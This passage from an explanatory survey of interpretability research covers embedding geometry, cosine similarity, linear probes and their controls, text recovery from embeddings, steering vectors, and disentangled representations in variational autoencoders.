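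There is also evidence that parallel directions help networks solve analogies. In an artificial task from *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), models learned individual facts first, then how to combine them, and later how to draw analogies between categories. The ability to draw analogies appeared after the embeddings of the two categories had lined up. It depended heavily on training settings, and larger models were not consistently better at it.

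### Circles for months and curves for years

Embeddings of words that differ in yes-or-no attributes form rectangles, but months have positions in a yearly cycle. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that how strongly two months associate in text depends almost entirely on the interval between them. For example, January and March associate about as strongly as June and August.

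Four seasons are enough to show what follows. Suppose that M is 1 for a season with itself, 0.2 for neighbouring seasons and −0.6 for opposite ones:

| | winter | spring | summer | autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| winter | 1 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| spring | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| summer | −0.6 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| autumn | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 1 |

Each row is the row above shifted one place to the right. The two strongest patterns are (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), both with eigenvalue 1.6. The formula for the vectors then puts winter at (0.89, 0), spring at (0, 0.89), summer at (−0.89, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.89). The four points are evenly spaced on a circle in the order of the seasons, although the calculation used only the table.

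Any table with this shifting structure has waves as its eigenvectors. For month m, let θ = 2πm/12. The embedding is then proportional to

(a₁ cos θ, a₁ sin θ, a₂ cos 2θ, a₂ sin 2θ, …)

The first pair of numbers traces a circle once a year, the second does so twice a year, and so on. Karkada and colleagues find that the association between months falls off roughly exponentially with the interval between them, and derive from this that aₙ is proportional to 1/√(1 + π²σ²n²), where σ is the interval, in half-years, over which the association falls to about a third. If σ is 1, the second wave is about half the size of the first. A plot of the two strongest patterns therefore shows a circle, and adding a third axis bends it into a saddle.

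Historical years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve with ripples. The waves also explain why a linear probe can read a year from a word vector. A weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, and each added wave improves the approximation. In theory, doubling the number of components halves the squared error, and embeddings of the years 1900 to 2020 roughly followed this rule.

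Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on word embeddings built from 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and on the internal vectors of Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model. In both, months formed circles and the years from 1700 to 2020 formed rippled curves. For American states, the strongest patterns varied gradually across the map, as they also did in EmbeddingGemma, the predecessor of the model described earlier. The theory predicted the relative sizes of the waves roughly correctly, but generally not their absolute sizes.

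The deviations are informative too. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia contains so much text about them. "May" sits off the circle in word embeddings because it is also a verb, so Karkada and colleagues left it out when they fitted the circle. In Gemma, the distortion faded from layer to layer if the prompt made clear that "May" was a month. For American states, Gemma's strongest pattern separated those whose names take two tokens, such as New York, from the rest, and was unrelated to geography.

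Karkada and colleagues tested whether the months still form a circle without the data that seem to define it. They describe the test as deleting all sentences in which two months appear together, but they actually edited the co-occurrence table, setting every entry for a pair of months to the value expected by chance. Surprisingly, embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in a circle in the correct order.

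The explanation is the same as for king and queen. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and many other words are seasonal too. Together, these words determine the positions of the months. In a smaller version of the experiment, ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, whereas the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The circle therefore comes from the whole seasonal vocabulary, and censoring a few word pairs can't remove it.

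A circle in Gemma's vectors for the months shows that the model has learned their order, but not that it uses the circle to calculate, say, which month comes five months after November.

### When is cosine similarity arbitrary?

Distances between embeddings can be trusted only as far as the training objective determines them. For some objectives, stretching the axes changes the angles between vectors but leaves all predictions the same, as we saw for word2vec. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) warn about cosine similarity for this reason in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* They study a recommender system that predicts how much a user will like an item from the dot product of the user's vector and the item's vector.

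Suppose film A has the vector (1, 2), film B has (1, −1), and a user has (3, 1). The user's predicted scores are 5 for A and 2 for B, and the films' cosine similarity is −0.32. If we triple the first number of every film's vector and divide the first number of every user's vector by three, the films become (3, 2) and (3, −1), and the user becomes (1, 1). The scores are still 5 and 2, but the films' cosine similarity is now 0.61.

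Whether training allows this stretching depends on the penalty for large numbers that engineers add to prevent overfitting. If the penalty applies to the product of the user and item vectors, as in one common method, all such stretchings are equally good. If it applies to each set of vectors separately, the solution is unique apart from rotations, which don't change the cosines. Steck and colleagues show that in an extreme case of the first method, with as many dimensions as items, one permitted stretching makes the cosine between any two different items zero.

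They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups. Three permitted ways of rescaling the same 50-dimensional solution gave very different similarities between items. They expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems, but their proofs cover only linear models.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) accepts the mathematics but rejects the general warning. Many modern embedding models, including the image and text model CLIP, rescale every vector to length 1 during training and compute the loss from the rescaled vectors. Suppose the vectors for the two films must have length 1, with A at (0.6, 0.8) and B at (0.8, −0.6). Tripling the first number of A gives (1.8, 0.8), which has length 1.97, so training can't reach that solution. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2cos(a, b), so distance and cosine always rank neighbours in the same order.

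Rescaling the vectors after training doesn't help, as Bouhsine stresses. Dividing a vector by its length doesn't change its direction, so the cosine in the first example stays at −0.32 or 0.61, depending on which solution training happened to find.

But Bouhsine's proof that fixed lengths remove the freedom has a gap. If the films are at (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), their cosine is −0.28. Multiplying the first numbers by 1.28 and the second numbers by 0.8 gives (0.77, 0.64) and (0.77, −0.64). Both vectors still have length 1 to within rounding, but their cosine is now 0.18, and a matching change to the user vectors would keep every score the same. This works because the two films have the same numbers apart from a sign. A large and varied set of items would normally rule out this kind of rescaling, so the defence holds for most practical purposes.

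The two sides therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Steck and colleagues recommend training with cosine similarity as one remedy. Their warning applies to word2vec and to many recommender systems, while the defence applies to models like EmbeddingGemma 2. For models of the first kind, *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) advises relying on quantities that stay the same when the coordinates change, such as the predicted scores.

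Cosine similarity reflects which pairs the training data treated as matches, so even when it is well defined, it may differ from what a person means by "similar". If a model learns to match questions with their answers, a question can end up closer to its answer than to another question on the same subject.

### Is every feature a direction?

Analogies suggested to many researchers that networks generally store each feature as a direction, so that adding a vector in that direction adds the feature. This idea is called the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage, Hume and colleagues popularised the term in 2022. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers that used it that year and 447 in 2025. Following a 2024 post by Smith, they distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis, in which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak form, in which some are.

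Plenty of evidence supports the weak form. Researchers have found directions for the sentiment of film reviews, the latitude and longitude of places, and the truth of statements. In the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, strengthening a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge made the model write more about the bridge.

Whether a linear probe succeeds can depend heavily on the choice of feature. Nanda and colleagues tried to use linear probes to read the state of an Othello board from the vectors of a network that had learned to predict moves. The probes were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time when classifying pieces as black or white, but 99 per cent of the time when classifying them as the current player's or the opponent's. A failed linear probe may therefore mean only that the researcher chose different categories from the ones the network uses.

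Lee and colleagues list several counterexamples to the strong form. Engels and colleagues found that language models represent the days of the week and the months in circles. Other studies found spiral representations of the numbers in two-digit sums. Csordás and colleagues trained a GRU, an older type of network, that stored the position of a token in concentric layers.

How far a circular arrangement undermines the interpretation of directions depends on what "direction" means. In the season example, the first number separates winter from summer and the second separates spring from autumn, so a linear probe with two outputs can read everything. But the circle doesn't fit the idea that each feature has its own direction and comes in different strengths, because a month like March doesn't vary in strength. Moving from one month to the next also means rotating the vector, which can't be done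 by adding the same vector every time.

The strong form is false, then, if these circles count as single features that the models use. The weak form has the opposite problem, because it is almost impossible to refute. Someone can always answer a counterexample by saying that it wasn't one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to name a model, a layer, a feature and a set of test inputs. The feature y is linearly represented there if some matrix W and shift b make the average error of

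W h(x) + b

as a prediction of y(x) smaller than a stated tolerance, where h(x) is the vector for input x. That the network uses the feature is a further claim.

The main theoretical arguments for linear features concern the last layer, where the model computes scores as a linear function of the vector and then converts them to probabilities with a fixed function. But experiments usually find the clearest linear features in the middle layers, and there is no settled explanation for this difference.

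Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, ask how much of a model's readable content is linear. They use "weak" for something more specific than Smith does, namely that a vector is a sum of straight and curved parts:

h = Σⱼ aⱼcⱼ + Σᵣ pᵣ

Each cⱼ is a fixed direction with a positive strength aⱼ, and each pᵣ is a point on a curved shape such as a circle. Mackey and colleagues separate the two sums by looking at how the vector h can change when the input changes slightly. Strengthening a straight feature cⱼ moves h along that feature's direction, while a point on a circle around zero can only move at right angles to the line from zero to the point. Keeping only the part of h that lies along the possible movements therefore preserves the straight features and removes the circular ones.

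A test of this used a small network that did two jobs at once: adding numbers on a 53-hour clock, for which it used two circles, and copying a list of eight numbers. Keeping only the straight part left copying almost perfect and reduced addition to chance. Keeping only the rest had the reverse effect.

In three language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, a tool then estimated which words the full vector, its straight part and its curved part each make more likely later on. On tests involving several languages, spelling mistakes, word associations and poetry, the straight part alone gave readings at least as good as those from the full vector. Two of the models differed on arithmetic. In OLMo 2, the curved part gave better readings than the full vector, and in Llama 3.2, removing either part made the readings worse. The separation is only approximate, because curved shapes other than spheres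 can leave traces in the straight part. The tool also reads vectors through a linear map, which may favour linear features.

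## Does predicting a property from a representation show that it is there?

If a probe correctly predicts a property of new inputs, the representation contains information about that property. Researchers often conclude more, for example that the network has learned the concept or relies on it, but those conclusions need other evidence.

For a numerical property y, such as latitude, the most common probe is ŷ = w·h + b, where h is the network's vector for an input at a chosen layer and ŷ is the prediction. The researcher picks the weights w and the constant b that minimise

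Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ|w|²

on one part of the data. The second term penalises large weights, which makes memorising harder. The rest of the data gives the score:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the average of the true values. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always guesses the average scores 0. For categories, the score is usually the share of correct answers.

### A map inside a language model

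Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures through Llama 2, a family of language models, and kept the vector at the last token of each name. With the largest model, linear probes scored 0.91 on latitude and longitude and 0.84 on year of death. A more flexible probe with 256 hidden neurons scored hardly any better on either. The lowest score was 0.36, for places within New York City.

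A probe can map places well from vectors that encode only which country each place is in, as Gurnee and Tegmark point out. Suppose every Norwegian place is at (1, 0, 0), every Spanish place at (0, 1, 0) and every Kenyan place at (0, 0, 1). A probe with weights w = (65, 40, 0) gives each place roughly the latitude of the middle of its country. The probe learned these latitudes from its training labels.

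To check for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when fitting the probe. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. This error, which is 0.5 for random guesses, rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when countries were left out. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction from the centre of the map but in the wrong location, which they call weak evidence for a real spatial feature.

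In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) left out whole continents, and every probe then did worse than guessing the average. Barenholtz also calculated that knowing only a place's country would give a score of 0.96 for latitude, compared with 0.88 for a probe on the smallest Llama 2 model. Within countries, that probe's predictions correlated at just 0.35 with the true latitudes. But the vectors contained more than country membership. When Barenholtz removed everything that country labels could linearly predict and trained a new probe on the remainder, the correlation within countries was 0.55.

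Barenholtz then ran the same test on fixed word vectors, which involve no processing of context. Averaging the GloVe vectors of the words in a name gave scores of about 0.5 for both places and dates. Fixed vectors for whole Wikipedia articles scored 0.79 on places and 0.80 on dates, compared with about 0.90 and 0.82 for Llama 2 on the same items. The article vectors had an advantage because each was already matched to the right place or person. Llama 2 still located places much more precisely, with a typical error of 758 kilometres against 2,448 for the article vectors.

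Llama 2 still contains information about latitude even though simpler word vectors do too, and we would expect it in both because of the co-occurrence patterns described earlier. But the comparison weakens the inference from "latitude is decodable" to "the model has an internal model of the world", because few people would say that a fixed table of word vectors has one.

### Could the probe have succeeded anyway?

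Word vectors are one baseline for a probe's score. Another is the probe's score when it is trained on meaningless labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used this baseline for probes that predicted each word's part of speech from ELMo, a 2018 language network. They randomly assigned one of the 45 labels to each distinct word and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. If "dog" is randomly given label 17, the probe can predict that label only by memorising it.

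| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes score about equally well on the real labels, but the one with 1,000 hidden neurons could have got most of its score by memorising words. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 neurons limited memorisation and barely lowered accuracy. Dropout, a common method that randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, didn't reliably help.

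This control has a weakness, because memorising a word's label also requires a vector that identifies the word. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that a lookup table with no learned weights can solve the random task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the vectors came from an untrained network. The difference in the table therefore depends on the representation as well as on the probe's power, which makes it hard to rank layers. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, but the second had the larger difference between real and random labels, perhaps because individual words are easier to identify in the first.

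Another way to limit the probe is to train it very little. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, constructed a time axis in commercial text embeddings by subtracting the vectors of a few late texts from those of a few early ones. Projecting American presidents' State of the Union speeches onto such an axis put them in roughly chronological order. Memorisation is unlikely to explain this result because the probe had so little training, but changes in vocabulary could.

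Probing an untrained network shows how well a probe can do without anything the network learned in training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics showed signs of social emotion in a dead fish, includes an experiment that used BERT, an early transformer, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Probes on every layer did better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of the network with random weights. Random layers scramble their input without destroying it, so a probe can still use cues from the words.

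The same paper reran the place experiment on a small model, Pythia-160m. Its token embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Passing them through randomised layers lowered this to 0.38, and the trained layers did somewhat better than the randomised ones. In Barenholtz's tests, the smallest Llama 2 model started at about 0.5 and reached 0.88 in its later layers. Training the later layers seems to add much more in the larger Llama model, although the two experiments averaged and scored the vectors differently.

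### Predicting how people describe ravens

Psychologists collect feature norms by asking people to describe concepts, which yields features such as "bird" and "animal" for "raven". Many researchers have predicted these features from word embeddings and taken success as evidence that the embeddings contain that knowledge. Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, tested this inference with BERT's token embeddings and three sets of norms. For comparison, they gave each concept randomly chosen features while keeping the number of features the same, and separately replaced all the norms with random numbers.

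| Norms | Real features | Shuffled features | Random numbers | Ceiling for real features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Buchanan | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Binder | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

Binder's norms are ratings, and the score is a rank correlation. The other two sets of norms are lists of features, scored with F1. F1 combines the share of the probe's ten best guesses that are right with the share of the true features found among those guesses. For a concept with 13 features, three right guesses out of ten give an F1 of 0.26.

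In Abdelhalim and colleagues' results, the scores for shuffled features were well above those for random numbers but only 33 to 41 per cent of those for real features. Part of each result therefore comes from the structure of the datasets, and the embeddings are the most obvious source of the rest. These figures don't support the paper's claim that shuffled features reached "nearly the same scores" as real ones, or its conclusion that the scores come from the datasets' structure and not from meaningful knowledge in the embeddings.

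The researchers found the ceiling by predicting each set of norms from itself, so that the input contained everything needed. The McRae ceiling is still only 0.27. *Prediction is not Explanation* (Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues, 2025), a fuller account of the same experiments, explains why. The method compresses 2,526 features into 25 numbers, and 67 per cent of the features belong to a single concept, so the probe can't learn them from other concepts. BERT's score of 0.25 therefore means that its vectors were almost as useful to this method as the norms themselves. The scores for Binder's ratings and McRae's features have different scales and ceilings, so the table doesn't show that embeddings capture Binder's ratings better.

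In another test, Abdelhalim and colleagues replaced only the category terms in the McRae norms, so that a raven might become a fruit, a musical instrument and a building instead of a bird, an animal and a scavenger. The score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23, which they take to show that the method is insensitive to meaning. But the average concept has 13.4 features, and most of them stayed correct. Still, category terms are shared by many concepts and should be relatively easy to predict, so one might expect a larger drop. A separate score for the category terms would test sensitivity to meaning better than the total score does.

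Herasimchyk and colleagues' case is strongest for the Binder norms. They replaced each rating with the difference in length between the concept's name and the feature's name, and the probe still scored 0.71, close to the 0.74 for real ratings. A likely reason is that the lengths of the feature names are the same for every concept, so a probe can get most of the ranking right without using the embedding. When they instead checked whether the predictions preserved each concept's ten nearest neighbours, the real ratings scored 0.56, the name lengths 0.30 and random numbers 0.19. This suggests that the embeddings carry information about which concepts people describe alike, even though a single score may not show how much a probe depends on the embedding.

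### Recovering a text from its embedding

A powerful decoder can sometimes recover every word of a text from its embedding, even when no single number in the embedding has a readable meaning. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained one network to guess a text from its embedding and a second to correct the guess. The second network compares the guess's embedding with the original, rewrites the text to bring the two closer, and repeats. With 50 rounds of correction and a search over several candidates, this method exactly recovered 92 per cent of 32-token texts. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) repeated the experiment and got 94 per cent.

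Longer texts are harder to reconstruct. Morris and colleagues scored 99 out of 100 for word overlap on short questions of about 15 tokens, but only 52 on news articles cut to 128 tokens.

The latest results are from November 2026, when Elaasar and Lopes (*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*) applied the same method to two commercial embedding models, using texts of 60 to 80 characters. From OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, they recovered 47 per cent of health-related instructions, 25 per cent of general ones and 10 per cent of code snippets, ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces. They used at most five rounds of correction and no search over candidates, so the lower figures don't show that newer embeddings reveal less. They also didn't test how well the decoder guesses without the embedding, so some of the success may come from its familiarity with common phrases.

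Vectors from inside language models can reveal just as much about the input text. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) reports exactly recovering up to 97.5 per cent of ten-token prompts from the last layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) also recovered GPT-2 prompts exactly, including sequences of random tokens, which a decoder can't guess from its knowledge of language.

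If a decoder can recover the whole text from an embedding, a powerful enough probe can find any property that can be worked out from the text, such as the number of vowels or whether the third word is a verb. It would find these properties whether or not training had organised the embedding around them. Researchers therefore prefer simple probes. A linear probe tests whether one multiplication can extract a property, which is more informative than showing that the information exists somewhere in the embedding. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes in a summary of this research that a linear probe's failure is weak evidence of absence, because the property may be present in a non-linear form.

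### From decodable to used

In the counting experiment at the start, a probe could read the number of shapes from vectors that had no effect on the network's answer. To find out whether a network uses a direction, researchers change the vector h along that direction and watch the output. If v is a vector of length 1 in that direction, they can remove the direction from h by replacing h with h − (h·v)v, or strengthen it by replacing h with h + αv, where α sets the size of the change. Adding such a vector to change a model's behavior is called steering.

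Gurnee and Tegmark found a neuron in Llama 2 whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as their time probe. They gave the model sentences saying that a famous song, film or book "was written in 19", and setting the neuron to different values changed which decade the model predicted. This is better evidence that the model uses the information than any probe score, but it comes from three examples and concerns a neuron whose weights resemble the probe's direction, not the direction itself.

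Steering can also provide evidence that is unavailable from word vectors. According to Barenholtz, Sofroniew and colleagues found directions for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that predicted what a story's character felt, and steering with these directions changed the model's behaviour. On similar stories that never named the emotion, Barenholtz's fixed word vectors picked the right one of twelve emotions 41 to 51 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for guessing. The decoding results alone are therefore weak evidence about Claude, but the behavioural effects add to them because a table of word vectors produces no behaviour.

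For some concepts, though, steering is unreliable. Tan and colleagues found that its effect varied greatly between behaviours, and on some inputs was the opposite of the intended one. To make a steering vector, researchers usually collect pairs of inputs with and without a behaviour, subtract the vectors in each pair and average the differences. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) later studied 36 behaviours in a Llama 2 chat model, and found that steering worked more reliably when these differences pointed in similar directions and when the examples with and without the behaviour were well separated along the steering vector.

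The circle of four seasons from the previous section shows how averaging can fail. The step from winter to spring is (−0.89, 0.89), and the step from summer to autumn is (0.89, −0.89). These cancel, as do the other two steps, so the average vector for "one season later" is zero even though the seasons are evenly spaced. Braun suggests that many behaviours are hard to steer for a similar reason, because no single direction approximates them well. If steering fails, the network may still use the concept in some other form.

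Steering can also succeed for the wrong reason. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a 2023 result by Makelov, Lange and Nanda, who showed that editing part of a vector can change a network's output by activating a pathway other than the one it normally uses. A made-up network shows how this can happen. Its vector has three numbers:

- The first is 1 for French text and −1 for English, but later layers ignore it.
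- The second is 0 for all text, although later layers would respond if it changed.
- The third is also 1 for French and −1 for English, and later layers use it to tell the languages apart.

The network outputs "French" if the third number plus twice the second is positive. An English text has the vector (−1, 0, −1), so the sum is −1 and the network outputs "English".

Now take the direction v = (0.71, 0.71, 0). French texts score 0.71 along v and English ones −0.71, because they differ in the first number, so a probe along v separates the languages perfectly. Suppose a researcher replaces the English text's score along v with the French one. The vector becomes (0, 1, −1). Because the second number has changed, the total becomes 1 and the answer changes to "French". The direction passes both a probing test and an editing test, even though the network never uses it on real text.

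Splitting the direction into its parts exposes the problem. Copying only the first number from a French text has no effect because later layers ignore it, and copying only the second has no effect because it is 0 for both languages. Another warning sign is that no real text produces a vector like (0, 1, −1). Knowing which parts to separate can be much harder in a real network.

Conversely, a network can use something even if removing it has no effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example with two internal units that both copy the input, which is 0 or 1, and an output that is 1 if either unit is 1. Setting one unit to 0 never changes the output, because the other still copies the input, even though both contribute in normal operation. Setting a unit to 1 when the input is 0 does change the output, which reveals the connection. Large networks often have such backup routes,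 so a removal test that finds no effect needs to be followed by other edits.

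## Can the axes of a latent space be made to match human concepts?

The axes of a latent space can sometimes be made to match human concepts, but only if the people training the network supply labels, extra information or assumptions along with the data. The goal is for each axis to represent one property of the input. For pictures of faces, one axis might represent head angle, another skin brightness and a third hair length. Such a representation is called disentangled, whereas in an entangled one, turning the head changes the values on several axes at once. Most of this research has used the variational autoencoder, which Kingma and Welling introduced in 2013.

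### The variational autoencoder

An ordinary autoencoder turns each input into a single point in the latent space, whereas a variational autoencoder (VAE) turns it into a small cloud of points. For each axis i, the encoder outputs a mean μᵢ and a spread σᵢ, and the program draws a code at random from that cloud:

zᵢ = μᵢ + σᵢεᵢ

Here εᵢ is noise from a bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1. The decoder rebuilds the input from z, and training maximises

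log p(x|z) − βD, with D = ½ Σ(μᵢ² + σᵢ² − ln σᵢ² − 1)

averaged over the noise. The first term is the log-probability that the decoder gives to the original input x, so it rewards good reconstruction. D is the divergence from the prior, a fixed cloud with mean 0 and spread 1 on every axis. An axis that always has mean 0 and spread 1 adds nothing to D, but it also carries no information about the input. An axis with mean 2 and spread 0.1 picks out a narrow range of values and adds 3.8. D is therefore a charge for information, and β sets the price. A standard VAE has β = 1, and a β-VAE usually has a larger value.

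To see what an axis does, researchers encode an image as a list of numbers, change the number for that axis in small steps, say from −3 to 3, keep the others fixed, and decode each result. If only the head turns, the axis seems to control head angle, at least for that image.

Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, trained β-VAEs on images of a blurry blob in different positions. With β = 1, the network spread the blob's position over four axes, and small steps in the latent space sometimes made the blob jump or split in two. With β = 150, it used two axes and the blob moved smoothly.

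They argue that a heavy penalty on information makes the network keep only what helps reconstruction most. As they relaxed the limit on information for images of simple shapes, the network encoded position first, then size, shape and finally rotation. However, they gave the network the true factors in this test, so it shows which information helps reconstruction most but not whether a network would find the factors by itself. They argue that each factor should get its own axis because factors need different amounts of precision and the encoder can only set precision separately for each axis.

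Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) gave this argument a mathematical form in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*. If the noise could be correlated between axes, rotating the codes would leave the objective unchanged for any β. Restricting the noise on each axis to be independent makes the objective depend on the rotation.

For example, suppose that one unit of position changes the image by 10 and one unit of size changes it by 1. If each has its own axis, with noise spreads of 0.01 and 0.1, the noise causes an average squared error of 10² × 0.01² + 1² × 0.1² = 0.02. After a 45-degree rotation, both axes mix position and size. To keep D almost the same, each axis then needs a spread of about 0.032, and the error rises to 0.10. Separate axes therefore give a lower training loss. But if both factors changed the image by 10, the rotation would make no difference. By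 this reasoning, horizontal and vertical axes for the blob would not give a β-VAE a lower loss than two diagonal ones.

Rolínek and colleagues call the effect accidental because engineers presumably chose independent noise for convenience. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024) shows that in a linear VAE, this choice fixes the axes except for their order and signs. A more recent test supports the explanation for non-linear networks. In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026), Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer replaced the independent noise with a more flexible distribution and kept the rest of a β-VAE the same. On images of coloured 3D shapes, a disentanglement score that runs from 0 to 1 fell from 0.53 to 0.18. On flat white shapes it fell from 0.19 to 0.10, so the restriction had not helped much there.

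The favoured axes are those that differ from one another in how much they change the pixels. People may have no name for these axes, and a property they care about, such as a slight smile, may change very few pixels.

### Why unlabelled data are not enough

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that unlabelled data alone cannot distinguish disentangled codes from entangled ones. For any set of independent factors, infinitely many entangled codes have the same distribution and can produce the same data.

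The proof constructs such a code. With two factors, size and brightness, it goes as follows:

1. Replace each factor's value with its percentile.
2. Replace each percentile with the matching value on a bell curve. Because the factors are independent, the cloud of all points is now perfectly round.
3. Rotate the cloud, which leaves its distribution unchanged.
4. Reverse step 2 and then step 1.

A shape at the 84th percentile for size and the 50th for brightness has bell-curve values of (1, 0). Rotating these by 45 degrees gives (0.71, −0.71), which correspond to the 76th and 24th percentiles. If only the size drops to the 50th percentile, both new percentiles move to 50. Each new number mixes size with brightness, yet across the whole dataset the two are independent of each other and have the same distributions as the original factors. A decoder that first reverses this transformation generates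 the same images just as often, so no method that uses only the images can determine which code is disentangled.

These steps are generally non-linear, so linear independent component analysis (ICA) avoids the problem. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved a similar limit on non-linear ICA in 1999. The theorem from Locatello and colleagues rules out a method that works for all data, but they acknowledge that a method could still succeed on data that suit it.

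They therefore trained more than 12,000 models, using six VAE methods, six penalty strengths and 50 random starts on each of seven datasets of simple images with known factors. They scored the models with six measures of disentanglement. One of these takes the information that the most informative axis carries about a factor and subtracts the information that the next-best axis carries about it. On average, the choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variation in scores, and method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent. The remaining 41 per cent came from the random start.

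This would matter less if people could recognise a good run, but all six measures require knowing the true factors. Measures that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, were poor guides. When the best settings from one dataset were used on another, they did at least as well as randomly chosen settings in only 59 per cent of trials.

For most of the methods, a stronger penalty generally made the sampled codes z less correlated across axes but, unexpectedly, made the means μ more correlated. People normally use the means as the representation.

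Locatello and colleagues found no reliable sign that classifiers needed fewer examples when they used more disentangled codes. They caution against drawing strong conclusions from this, because few of their models were well disentangled.

### What extra information is enough?

The most direct way to match axes to human concepts is to use labels. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) explains that a few fully labelled examples can supervise the code directly. This ties axes to named concepts, but someone must choose the concepts in advance. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) analyses weaker forms of labelling, such as labelling only some factors or ranking two images by one factor, and what they can guarantee.

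Pairs of inputs can replace labels if the inputs in each pair differ in only a few factors. Between two frames of a video, for example, a robot's arm may move while the lighting and background stay the same. In a disentangled code, only the axes for the arm would then change. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) proved that such pairs are enough to learn a disentangled code, even if nobody records which factors changed. The theorem assumes independent factors, a smooth and reversible process that turns factors into images, unlimited data and a known number of changed factors.

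The pairs must also differ enough in which factors they share. If head angle and hair length are always shared together, any mixture of the two is shared as well, and the pairs can't separate them. Pairs that share every factor can't fix the axes by themselves, because they also share every mixture of the factors. *Neural operator discovery from heterogeneous trajectories* (2026) nevertheless applies the theorem to such pairs and concludes that they fix the axes apart from order and sign.

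The method estimates which factors a pair shares by measuring how far apart the two images' clouds are on each axis and setting a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest differences. If the differences are 0.1, 0.2 and 4, the threshold is 2.05. The first two axes fall below it, so the method averages the two images' values on those axes, and only the third can represent the change. In tests with over 15,000 models on five datasets, including photographs of a real robot, this reliably produced disentangled codes, and picking good models didn't require labels.

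An auxiliary variable is something observed along with each input, such as the time of recording. Suppose size and brightness vary equally in the morning, but brightness varies twice as much as size in the evening. If we plot size against brightness, the morning points form a round cloud and the evening points form a stretched one. A rotation that leaves the round cloud unchanged tilts the stretched one, so the rotated axes are no longer independent in the evening. The time of recording can help identify the original axes only if the factors are independent within each period and their distributions differ enough between periods. *DSReg* (2026) reviews several versions of this idea, including some that use the dependence between successive moments, and concludes that all of them rely on structure from outside the training objective.

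A penalty on the number of connections between axes and measurements can help disentangle the axes if each factor affects only some of the measurements. It favours disentangled axes because an entangled axis affects every measurement that any of its factors affects. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) requires that, for each factor, a subset of the measurements singles it out. It also assumes that the factors are independent, or that a known variable, such as the source of the data, accounts for their dependence. The sparsity assumption may suit some scientific measurements better than photographs, where a change in lighting can affect almost every pixel.

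Simon and colleagues use no information beyond the images and allow the factors to depend on each other. They assume instead that small changes to different factors change the image in directions at right angles, and that every combination of factor values can occur. These assumptions, together with some technical conditions, determine the factors apart from their order and the scale on each axis. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) derives related results from how factors act on the data, also without statistical assumptions.

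Simon and colleagues trained 720 models on synthetic data with three, six or nine factors. Models with the right-angle constraint often recovered the factors almost perfectly, while models without it failed to recover them. The impossibility theorem only rules out success without assumptions, and Simon and colleagues added two strong ones, so their result is compatible with the theorem, although they present it as a challenge.

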